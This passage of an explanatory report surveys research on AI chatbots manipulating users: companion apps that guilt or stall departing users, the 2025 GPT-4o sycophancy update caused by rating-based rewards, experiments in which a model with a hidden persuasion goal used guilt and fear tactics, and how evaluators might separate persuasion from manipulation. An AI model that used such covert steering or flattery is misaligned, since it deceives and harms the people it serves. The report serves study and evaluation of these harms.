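| How the chatbot replied to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Said it wanted to tell them one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
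| Pretended to grab their arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asked if they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Said it existed only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics increased engagement, but the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, as people wrote back to complain. One person asked "Are you threatening me?", which would count as engagement in a message log. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely.

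The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who needed to leave. They also had no history with the chatbot. Guilt had no detectable effect here, but it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others. An A/B test that counted minutes for a day could therefore favour a version that loses customers over a year. De Freitas and colleagues stress this danger, which gives companies a selfish reason to let people go. That reason is weaker for the tactic of promising one more thing, which kept people longest but drew milder reactions than needy and coercive language.

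Some AI companions coax users to keep talking even before they say goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that end every turn with another question. One man told his companion that he felt down and that talking about it made him feel better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and offered to sweet-talk him. Another user's companion told him, as he left for school, that it wanted to hear about his day that night. A friend might say the same thing, so it is hard to object to any single message of this kind.

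The apps around these chatbots push in the same direction. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that an audit of five popular companion apps found many game-like features and dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The market grew from 16 active apps in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, so a company that lets users leave without pressure competes with many others that may not.

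### The flattering update

General-purpose chatbots also learn from approval. In April 2025 this went wrong when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

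A hypothetical example shows how that can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer is 2 points ahead on the main reward alone, but if the two rewards count equally, the flattering answer averages 7.5 and the honest one 6.5. The honest answer scores higher overall only if the main reward has more than two-thirds of the weight.

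The update then passed most of its checks. It did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the positive results, and it released the model because users had responded well.

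The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used their approval to judge the result. If people tend to like flattery at first, both the training and the test will favor it, and the test will seem to confirm that the training worked. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

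OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned to let some volunteers try new models early. It did not promise to stop using ratings, and it had a reasonable case for keeping them, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

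This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The commercial pressure continued. According to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo, OpenAI's executives worried in October 2025 that a safer ChatGPT was failing to connect with users, and they aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

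### What people approve of

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. The largest study of this question is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic.

They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. The researchers therefore looked mainly for disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. There are three kinds:

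| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms false or unknowable claims | It tells someone that everyday coincidences prove an organised plot against them |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands over moral judgments | It declares a partner toxic and says the user must leave |
| Action distortion | The user hands over personal decisions | It writes romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and the user sends them unchanged |

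To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. A small Claude model first filtered out those with little relevance, such as technical requests, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one on a scale from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software.

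The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

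To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across different topics, which makes it less likely that people simply give better ratings to conversations about some topics, such as relationships, than to others, such as coding.

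When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average if people had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't their own, but still above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

The ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to tap thumbs up. The figure for value judgments deserves the least weight because, when the researchers checked their classifier, they couldn't find any clear examples for it to detect.

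The result for false beliefs is more troubling for anyone who trains models on ratings. Most of these users still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they thought the conversation had gone well. Cursor argues that users expose a model's tricks, but they can only do so if they discover the fault, and these users hadn't. A developer who rewarded thumbs up would be rewarding the error for as long as users failed to notice it.

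The study is observational, so it doesn't show that disempowering answers cause higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating in the analysis covered a whole conversation. Some people may have had good reasons to want a firm answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a human wish to defer to others that would persist even if people had longer to think.

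All of the data comes from one company's chatbot. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different people, so their rates could be higher or lower. The automated ratings were also approximate. Across 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 matched a person's severity labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

### Does a preference model filter it out?

Companies seldom train directly on raw thumbs-up ratings. They more often use a preference model that also reflects other criteria. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, would favour disempowering answers.

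The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a user who wanted the assistant to confirm or decide something, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. From a small set of these replies, the researchers then picked the one the preference model scored highest, and they repeated this with larger sets. Larger sets select more strongly for replies that the preference model scores highly.

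For comparison, they did the same with two artificial scorers, one that always chose a disempowering reply when there was one and another that always avoided it. With the standard preference model, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the selection became stronger.

This is better than the user ratings would suggest, since a model that had learned only to copy them might have raised the share of disempowering answers. But if a chatbot already gives such answers to these questions, selecting the replies the preference model scores highest would leave most of them in place. Full training could also amplify a preference too slight to show up in a choice among 32 replies.

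The invented prompts were unusually likely to trigger the problem, so the test can't measure how often it arises in normal use. The grader was also noisy. The researchers found replies that it had classified differently for no apparent reason, and others that gave the same advice and differed only in a phrase such as "but you know best".

One of their examples shows how fine the distinction can be. A user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The grader marked the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it much higher than the second, at 0.84 compared with −0.14. Many people would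 also prefer the first reply.

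## Can evaluators separate persuasion from manipulation?

When Vonschallen and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot discuss investments with people, they counted it as a success if people moved resources towards the chatbot's recommendation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also had a language model talk to people about dividing money between investments, but counted the same kind of movement as a proxy for harm.

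Vonschallen and colleagues treated the model as an adviser, whereas Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal to find out how far it could steer people. But a shift of £200 from one fund to another looks the same in both datasets.

Some safety researchers make compliance part of the definition of harm. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, showed 120 people a mixture of neutral and manipulative replies from a language model and scored each person's "behavioral vulnerability" as

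a × compliance + b × (1 − trust calibration) + c × emotional reactivity,

where a, b and c are weights. Vulnerability therefore rises whenever compliance does, however good the advice. Even neutral replies produced an average score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. One group of supposedly manipulative replies appealed to moral or communal benefit, and these scored 0.46. A researcher testing charity appeals would have recorded compliance with such a reply as a success.

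### Is a guilt-inducing reminder manipulative?

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Most behaviour-change software has the same purpose, so a definition of manipulation needs a further condition. Philosophers disagree about what that condition should be.

Suppose an exercise app with a cartoon coach sends a message to someone who has skipped three walks: "Your coach waited for you again today. Please don't let her down." The user feels guilty and goes for a walk.

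*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. By this definition, an app that tries to make a user feel guilty hasn't manipulated them if they see at once what it is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide, as they do with the many other influences they face.

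People readily call a guilt trip manipulative even when they can see exactly what is going on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle raises this as an objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence, and points out that nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss too. He also describes a possible fix from the philosopher Radim Belohrad, requiring only that the manipulator's intent be hidden. The user might notice the guilt but not know that the company chose the message to keep people subscribed.

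On Noggle's account, which Akbulut and colleagues draw on, a manipulator puts someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, whether or not the person notices. A cartoon can't be let down, so a user who feels guilty about letting her down is mistaken, and the reminder is manipulative. If the user had promised to walk with a real friend, a message that made them feel guilty about forgetting might be fair. In the encyclopedia, Noggle similarly suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. The drawback for an evaluator is that somebody has to decide how guilty a person should feel about a missed walk.

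Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted concepts that also work for software whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They identify four:

- Incentives: whether influencing people in this way raises the system's reward in training. An app that learns from step counts has an incentive to use guilt if guilt gets people walking.
- Intent: whether the system acts on that incentive reliably, as if it were planning, or merely hit on a guilty phrase by chance. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
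- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of what the system is trying to change and how.
- Harm: whether the person would have been better off without the influence.

Awareness, harm and intent are hard to combine into a definition of manipulation. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires an estimate of how the person would have changed anyway, and a view about which changes are bad. A definition that leaves out intent would count accidental influence as manipulation, but nobody agrees on how to measure intent in a language model.

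Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and assent, and coercion if people know about it and don't assent. Coercion fits the reminder badly, because Susser and colleagues use the word for influence that leaves someone with only one reasonable choice, and the user can always swipe the message away.

Whether the reminder was persuasion or manipulation could therefore depend on what the user noticed, whether the guilt was deserved, how the company chose the message, or how the walk affected the user. The app's log shows that the user went for a walk, but evaluators can't determine any of these things from it.

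Researchers also disagree about why manipulation matters. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a published reply, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. Even Susser and colleagues accept that some manipulation may be justified. For example, they think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly being manipulative, but that the benefit could outweigh the harm.

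### A model with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the tactics and the effects. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the question and then gave their opinion again. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, and the more effective one also had a higher risk of side effects.

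The experimenters randomly assigned about a third of participants to each way of learning more:

- The control group turned over information cards that favoured one side.
- A second group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model from late 2025. It had a covert goal of winning them over to one side, but instructions not to invent information or deceive them.
- A third group talked to the same model with a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

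The experimenters checked whether belief grew stronger in participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side, and whether it crossed the midpoint in everyone else. They then offered each participant a chance to make a commitment and to give up some money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group that, unknown to them, didn't exist. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser about their chosen portfolio and stake a further £1 bonus on it. In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

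| | Belief grew stronger | Belief flipped | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Manipulative instructions highest, cards lowest | Both AI groups above cards | No significant difference | Both AI groups above cards |
| Health | Goal-only group below cards | Manipulative instructions highest | No significant difference | No significant difference |

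Some of these outcomes don't clearly indicate harm. Someone who asks to see a professional before taking a supplement or investing their savings is probably being careful, but the request counts towards the model's influence. Participants who staked their bonus expected to double it, keep it or lose half. If those three results were equally likely, the average staked bonus would have grown by about a sixth. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure persuasive efficacy, and it is much the same as the compliance rate in a design study, with a control group added.

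### Do the tactics do the work?

In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other people, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only a goal.

The lower figure may matter more, since a company can easily give a chatbot a sales target without asking for tricks. It also understates how many people encounter a tactic, because each conversation had at least five replies. If the tactics had appeared at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations in the goal-only group would have contained at least one, and 84% in the other group. The true shares are probably lower, since a model that uses guilt once may well use it again in the same conversation.

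But in public policy, the instructions to manipulate made no significant difference to how often the model succeeded on any of the four measures. If the three subjects had similar numbers of participants, each policy group had about 1,100 people. With groups that size, the experiments would probably have detected a large difference but could have missed one of a few percentage points.

The model with manipulative instructions would score more than three times worse than the other on a test that counts tactics, but about the same on a test of its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure process and outcome separately.

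This result is partly encouraging, because if scaremongering and guilt add little, developers can forbid them without making a chatbot much less persuasive. Telling political chatbots to make up information likewise didn't make them more persuasive. But the result also means that forbidding these tactics would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact. About 91% of replies in the goal-only group contained none of the eight tactics, and the model still changed more minds than the cards did.

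That model also hid its goal. On Belohrad's version of the hidden-influence account, every conversation in both AI groups could count as manipulation, including those without guilt or fear. Even the cards might, since they covertly favoured one side. No group in the study talked to a model that openly stated whose side it was on. Such a group would have shown how much of the effect depended on concealment.

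Akbulut and colleagues also examined whether certain tactics were associated with changes in people's beliefs or actions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with people agreeing with the model or doing what it encouraged. Conversations in which the model maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings more often ended with a change of belief. These results call for caution because the team had to revise the analysis after finding a data-filtering error, and they didn't adjust for multiple comparisons.

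It also can't show that guilt backfires. People may resent obvious pressure (reactance), or the model may have used guilt because someone was already resisting. Experimenters would have to assign the tactics at random to tell these explanations apart.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments and give up money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A safety test based on belief could therefore rank countries in the opposite order from one based on compliance.

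### Can software detect manipulation from a transcript?

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a test that needs only the text of a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, in 1,000 scenarios on topics such as shopping, loneliness and career plans. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, using the advising model's written reasoning as well as its replies.

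The researchers then changed the instructions for two of the models, as a company deploying a chatbot might. DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably. When told to steer the user towards an option, prolong the conversation or increase dependence, it scored 0.70 points higher for encouraging dependency and 0.36 higher for emotional blackmail. When told to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, it scored 1.41 and 1.03 points lower. Neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the model's use of the most obviously risky tactics stayed the same.

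A safety score for DeepSeek's default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with instructions from a shop or a dating app. The default may be a better guide for GPT-5.4, at least with instructions as mild as these.

The scoring is open to question. When DeepSeek was instructed to respect autonomy, its scores for obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging" rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that this may reflect cautious wording rather than manipulation. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher for sandbagging also tended to meet more resistance from users. If a benchmark counts caution as manipulation, it will penalise models for not pressuring users.

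Yue and colleagues also found that the simulated user resisted much less when manipulation scores were higher (a correlation of −0.89). Each point in that analysis averages 200 conversations, which hides most of the variation between them, and no real person took part.

The link almost disappears with real people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran several existing tests for manipulation and deception on the transcripts, but the results had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with belief change, and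 the correlation was weak (0.14).

Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to predict each person's new rating from the transcript and the old rating. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual outcomes (between 0.38 and 0.46). But the best model was typically off by about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone.

The detectors still have some use despite these results, since a detector may be right that a reply was manipulative even if the person saw through it. The study's main measure also ignores direction, so someone who moved away from the model's advice counts the same as someone who moved toward it. But a developer who reduces the number of flagged messages can't assume that the chatbot now influences people less.

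### What users notice, and what they like anyway

If covertness matters, evaluators also need to know what people notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied dark patterns that work through a chatbot's wording rather than screen layout. For each of 11 scenarios, they showed 34 adults under 30 one reply with a dark pattern and one without, and asked whether anything felt manipulative.

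Of 34 people, 31 objected when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only 19 noticed when a reply padded out the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. People tended to miss tactics that resembled ordinary politeness or thoroughness. If manipulation is influence that its target doesn't notice, as the hidden-influence account holds, the same flattering reply would have manipulated about half of these people but not the others, so no detector could judge correctly from the text alone whether it was manipulative.

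One participant felt warmed by a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication, and felt deceived only after reading a more careful alternative, which people rarely see outside a study.

Others recognised a dark pattern and preferred it. One said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Shi and colleagues report that people preferred the manipulative reply in 57 (18%) of the 310 cases where they had recognised it. That figure is approximate because the paper's totals are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues give an overall recognition rate of 83%, but also report that the average participant spotted about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%).

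Carroll and colleagues would presumably say that these people had been persuaded, since they knew what the chatbot was doing and didn't mind. On Noggle's account, they may have been manipulated. The flattering chatbot had been asked to guess the user's IQ, and if users believed an inflated number, it had put them in a faulty mental state, however much they enjoyed it.

A designer who measured only compliance would have particular reason to choose tactics that people don't notice. Shi and colleagues cite Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that subtle on-screen dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

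### Persuasion that helps

Deliberate influence is not always harmful. Carroll and colleagues point out that software for teaching mathematics has to change what students believe, and that people can ask to be influenced. They also note that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not clearly manipulative, even though the pictures tell most smokers nothing new.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), whose work Shen and colleagues cite, found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is a well-known example of beneficial persuasion by AI, but a test that treated any change of belief as harm would count it as a failure. The change looks like a benefit because people can judge it by whether the theory is true, not just by how much belief changed. If the theory is false, the AI has helped someone out of a faulty mental state.

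In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, which would count as harm by the same standard.

Many political questions have no accepted answer to check against. Hewitt and colleagues compared the opinion changes that language models cause with those in deliberative polls, where people study and discuss an issue before giving their views. Both changes went in the same direction, which is some evidence that the models were moving people towards views they might have reached by thinking harder. This evidence would be weaker if the polls' briefing materials were one-sided.

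### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that influence people through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Applying the ban therefore requires evidence of both the technique and its actual or likely harm. A guilt-inducing exercise reminder would almost certainly be legal, since going for a walk rarely causes significant harm. The same message might be illegal in an app that pushed people with eating disorders to exercise more.

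The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records no formal enforcement action under Article 5 as of April 2026, when national authorities could not yet impose fines but were due to gain that power in August. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, keeping the existing bans and adding two more to Article 5. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

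Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model meets the threshold of significant harm, because no ethics board would let them cause such harm. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring much smaller effects, such as a participant's willingness to give up part of a bonus. They add that small harms to individuals could become large ones across a society. Such an experiment can show that a model can change what people do, but a regulator would need other evidence, such as user complaints or records of what happened to users afterwards, to show that the change is likely to do significant harm.

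## Which measures reflect the user's own goals and judgment?

Complaints and follow-up records can show a regulator that a system harmed its users, but they usually arrive too late to help anyone choose between two designs. In an ordinary trial, researchers could replace or supplement compliance with four kinds of measure: progress on goals users set for themselves, users' later approval, questionnaires about psychological needs, and tests of how a model behaves.

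Suppose an assistant urges its users to take a half-hour walk every day. Researchers could calculate the compliance rate from just a log of who walked.

### Goals set in advance

To measure progress on a user's own goal, the researcher asks for the goal before the assistant gives any advice. Someone who states a goal after ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot may be repeating what it suggested. One user may write "walk five days a week until June", another "have the energy to play with my grandchildren". The user and the researcher also agree on what would count as success. Clinicians use a version of this called goal attainment scaling, which scores results from -2 to +2, with 0 as the expected result.

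Some evidence suggests that it matters whose goal the user is pursuing. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) cite Ng and colleagues' meta-analysis of 184 health studies, which found that people change their behaviour more effectively, and for longer, when the motivation is their own. This is a good reason to ask about goals, but it doesn't show that scoring apps this way identifies the better apps.

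Deciding how to count people who refuse or leave is difficult. Suppose 100 people set a goal, 40 reach it, 30 fall short and 30 tell the assistant to stop. The success rate is 40% if leaving counts as failure, 57% if researchers exclude the people who left, and 70% if leaving counts as success. Counting leaving as success makes little sense, because an app so irritating that everyone left on the first day would score 100%. But counting it as failure gives designers a reason to make leaving difficult.

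A better approach is to treat leaving as an acceptable result and contact the people who left to find out whether they met their goal. If 12 of the 30 reached it without the assistant, 52 of the 100 succeeded in total. The researchers can compare that success rate with the rate in a random group who set goals but never had the assistant.

The ease of refusing needs its own measure. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for evaluating personal AI agents, suggests checking whether an agent accepts a refusal, offers alternatives and asks for confirmation before consequential actions. An agent can complete the task and still fail, for instance by hiding a trade-off or pressing the user towards one option. When the stakes are high, the proposal also doesn't allow a good average to offset a severe failure. That seems right for the walking assistant too, because the progress of 49 users doesn't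 excuse ignoring a fiftieth who asks it to stop.

Serving the user's goal can be hard even for a capable model when a company's interests conflict with the user's. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents acting for an invented user through a platform with different goals. Across 17 open-weight models, the most faithful agents were also the least intrusive. The platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent caused more trouble than the platform's ranking of options. Giving the models a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap between them and a simple rule-based agent.

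Stated goals also leave out things the user cares about. Someone can meet a walking target by skipping dinner with the family every night, and people don't think to add "without missing dinner" when they set the target. Many people also come to a chatbot with a question and no goal, and if asked for a goal, they may make one up to be polite.

### Would they choose it again?

Reflective endorsement captures some of what goals miss, because people give it after they have lived with the result. The simplest way to measure it is to ask whether they regret the choice. People sometimes express regret unprompted. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

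Economists prefer to ask what people would give up for something. One careful example is *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016), which studied home energy reports. These one-page letters compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and offer tips for saving. A utility in upstate New York randomly assigned about half of 19,929 households to receive up to four reports over a winter. Allcott and Kessler then gave the recipients seven choices between a cheque with four more reports the next winter and a cheque without them, varying the cheque amounts.

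Someone who chooses a $9 cheque and four reports over a $10 cheque values the reports at a dollar or more, while someone who chooses the $9 cheque alone over a $10 cheque and four reports pays a dollar to avoid them. The choices had real consequences because a lottery picked one of the seven and each respondent got what they had chosen in it.

On average, people were willing to pay a little under $3 for another winter of reports. The average conceals a lot of disagreement:

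| What respondents would do | Share |
|---|---|
| Pay $9 or more to get the reports | 20% |
| Take them free, or pay something under $9 | 46% |
| Turn them down free, but not give up $1 to avoid them | 19% |
| Give up $1 or more to avoid them | 15% |

So 34% didn't want the reports even for free, and 15% would pay to stop them, including about 6% who would pay at least $9. Yet only 16 of the roughly 10,000 households that received the reports had opted out by the following September, even though opting out took only a phone call. The low number of opt-outs would therefore have been a badly misleading measure of approval.

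The reports worked by the usual standard, cutting gas use by about 1% in the second winter. But people gave up money, time and comfort, and some felt pressured. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, puts these costs at about $2.10 per household. The net gain to society, after allowing for the cost of the letters and the effects on pollution and the utility's profits, was $0.77. An evaluation that ignored the recipients' costs would have put the gain at about $2.87. The published study, Allcott and Kessler (2019), estimates that the standard method overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7.

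Willingness to pay also reflected feelings that gas use doesn't measure. In a phone survey, 39% of respondents expected future reports to save them no gas, but some of them would still pay to receive the reports and others would pay to avoid them. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered what they would pay by $0.69, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

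These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Only about a quarter of the households responded to either survey. Retired people were willing to pay less, perhaps because they had less money to spare, and a measure in dollars gives less weight to people with less to spare. Allcott and Kessler also have to assume that people know what the reports do for them. They think this is reasonable after a winter of letters but say it would fail for someone unaware of their own bias, such as a procrastinator who sees no need for a device that would commit them to a plan. This is a problem for the walking assistant, whose users may well include people who overrate their willpower.

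### Approval that the assistant produced

A more basic objection is that the assistant may have created the user's approval. If it persuades someone that walking shows discipline, they may later take pride in their walks for that reason. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs rated the conversations above average.

One response is to ask users again after telling them what the system was trying to do. In the study reported in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion built on a language model. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed Day's goal for each conversation. Researchers studying the walking assistant could similarly show users that it had chosen its wording to keep them subscribed, then ask whether they still wanted it. In the experiment with sponsored books, such a disclosure changed some people's minds, but not most.

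Approval is a weak measure if people approve of good and bad advice about equally, so researchers can also check how far it falls for advice they know is worse. In the experiment on investment funds, satisfaction was only slightly lower when the chatbot promoted the inferior fund. Participants gave that rating immediately. Approval given months later may better distinguish good advice from bad, but this needs testing.

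The two checks address the worry that people approve only because they lack a fact the designer has, or that they would approve of anything. They don't remove all influence on people's judgment. But people also get their values from parents, teachers and friends, and few people think this makes all their later judgments worthless.

### Questionnaires about needs

According to self-determination theory, people's motivation and well-being depend on three psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly and in line with one's own values), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Psychologists measure these with questionnaires, usually by averaging people's agreement with a set of statements.

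Peters and colleagues adapted the questionnaires to technology in a model called METUX, for Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience. Its main idea is that a product can satisfy a need in one part of someone's life and frustrate it in another, so researchers should ask about six "spheres" separately. For the walking assistant, the questions might be:

| Sphere | What to ask | Instrument |
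|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did you install it willingly, or did someone make you? | ACTA |
| Interface | Does using it leave you feeling capable and in control? | TENS-Interface |
| Task | Is tracking your steps satisfying or frustrating? | TENS-Task |
| Behaviour | Do you feel willing and able to walk? | An exercise-needs scale |
| Life | Do you spend more time on it than you feel you should? | TENS-Life |
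| Society | Are people in general better off for it? | Population well-being surveys |

The first question is a useful supplement to goals because it can show that a user's "own" target came from an employer. The fifth helps distinguish engagement from addiction, because a game can satisfy every need while someone plays it and still leave them too little time for friends and sleep.

The theory has more evidence than most in this area. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, described by Peters and colleagues, players enjoyed an exercise game more and were more eager to play again when the researchers switched on a feature that supported autonomy. The players' sense of autonomy accounted for the link between the feature and these outcomes. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* found that need satisfaction at the interface and task levels predicted students' engagement, learning and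 well-being. But much of this evidence is about engagement, and the model's desirable outcomes of adoption include purchases and downloads. A company could use the first few questionnaires to sell more subscriptions without ever using the one about life.

Peters and colleagues also argue that designing for psychological needs is always safe, because nobody can feel too autonomous or too competent. This is hard to accept for competence, because a flattering chatbot can make people feel more capable than they are, and someone who feels capable enough to ignore chest pain on a walk is in danger. The questionnaires record only how people feel, so they will miss any manipulation that leaves people feeling free.

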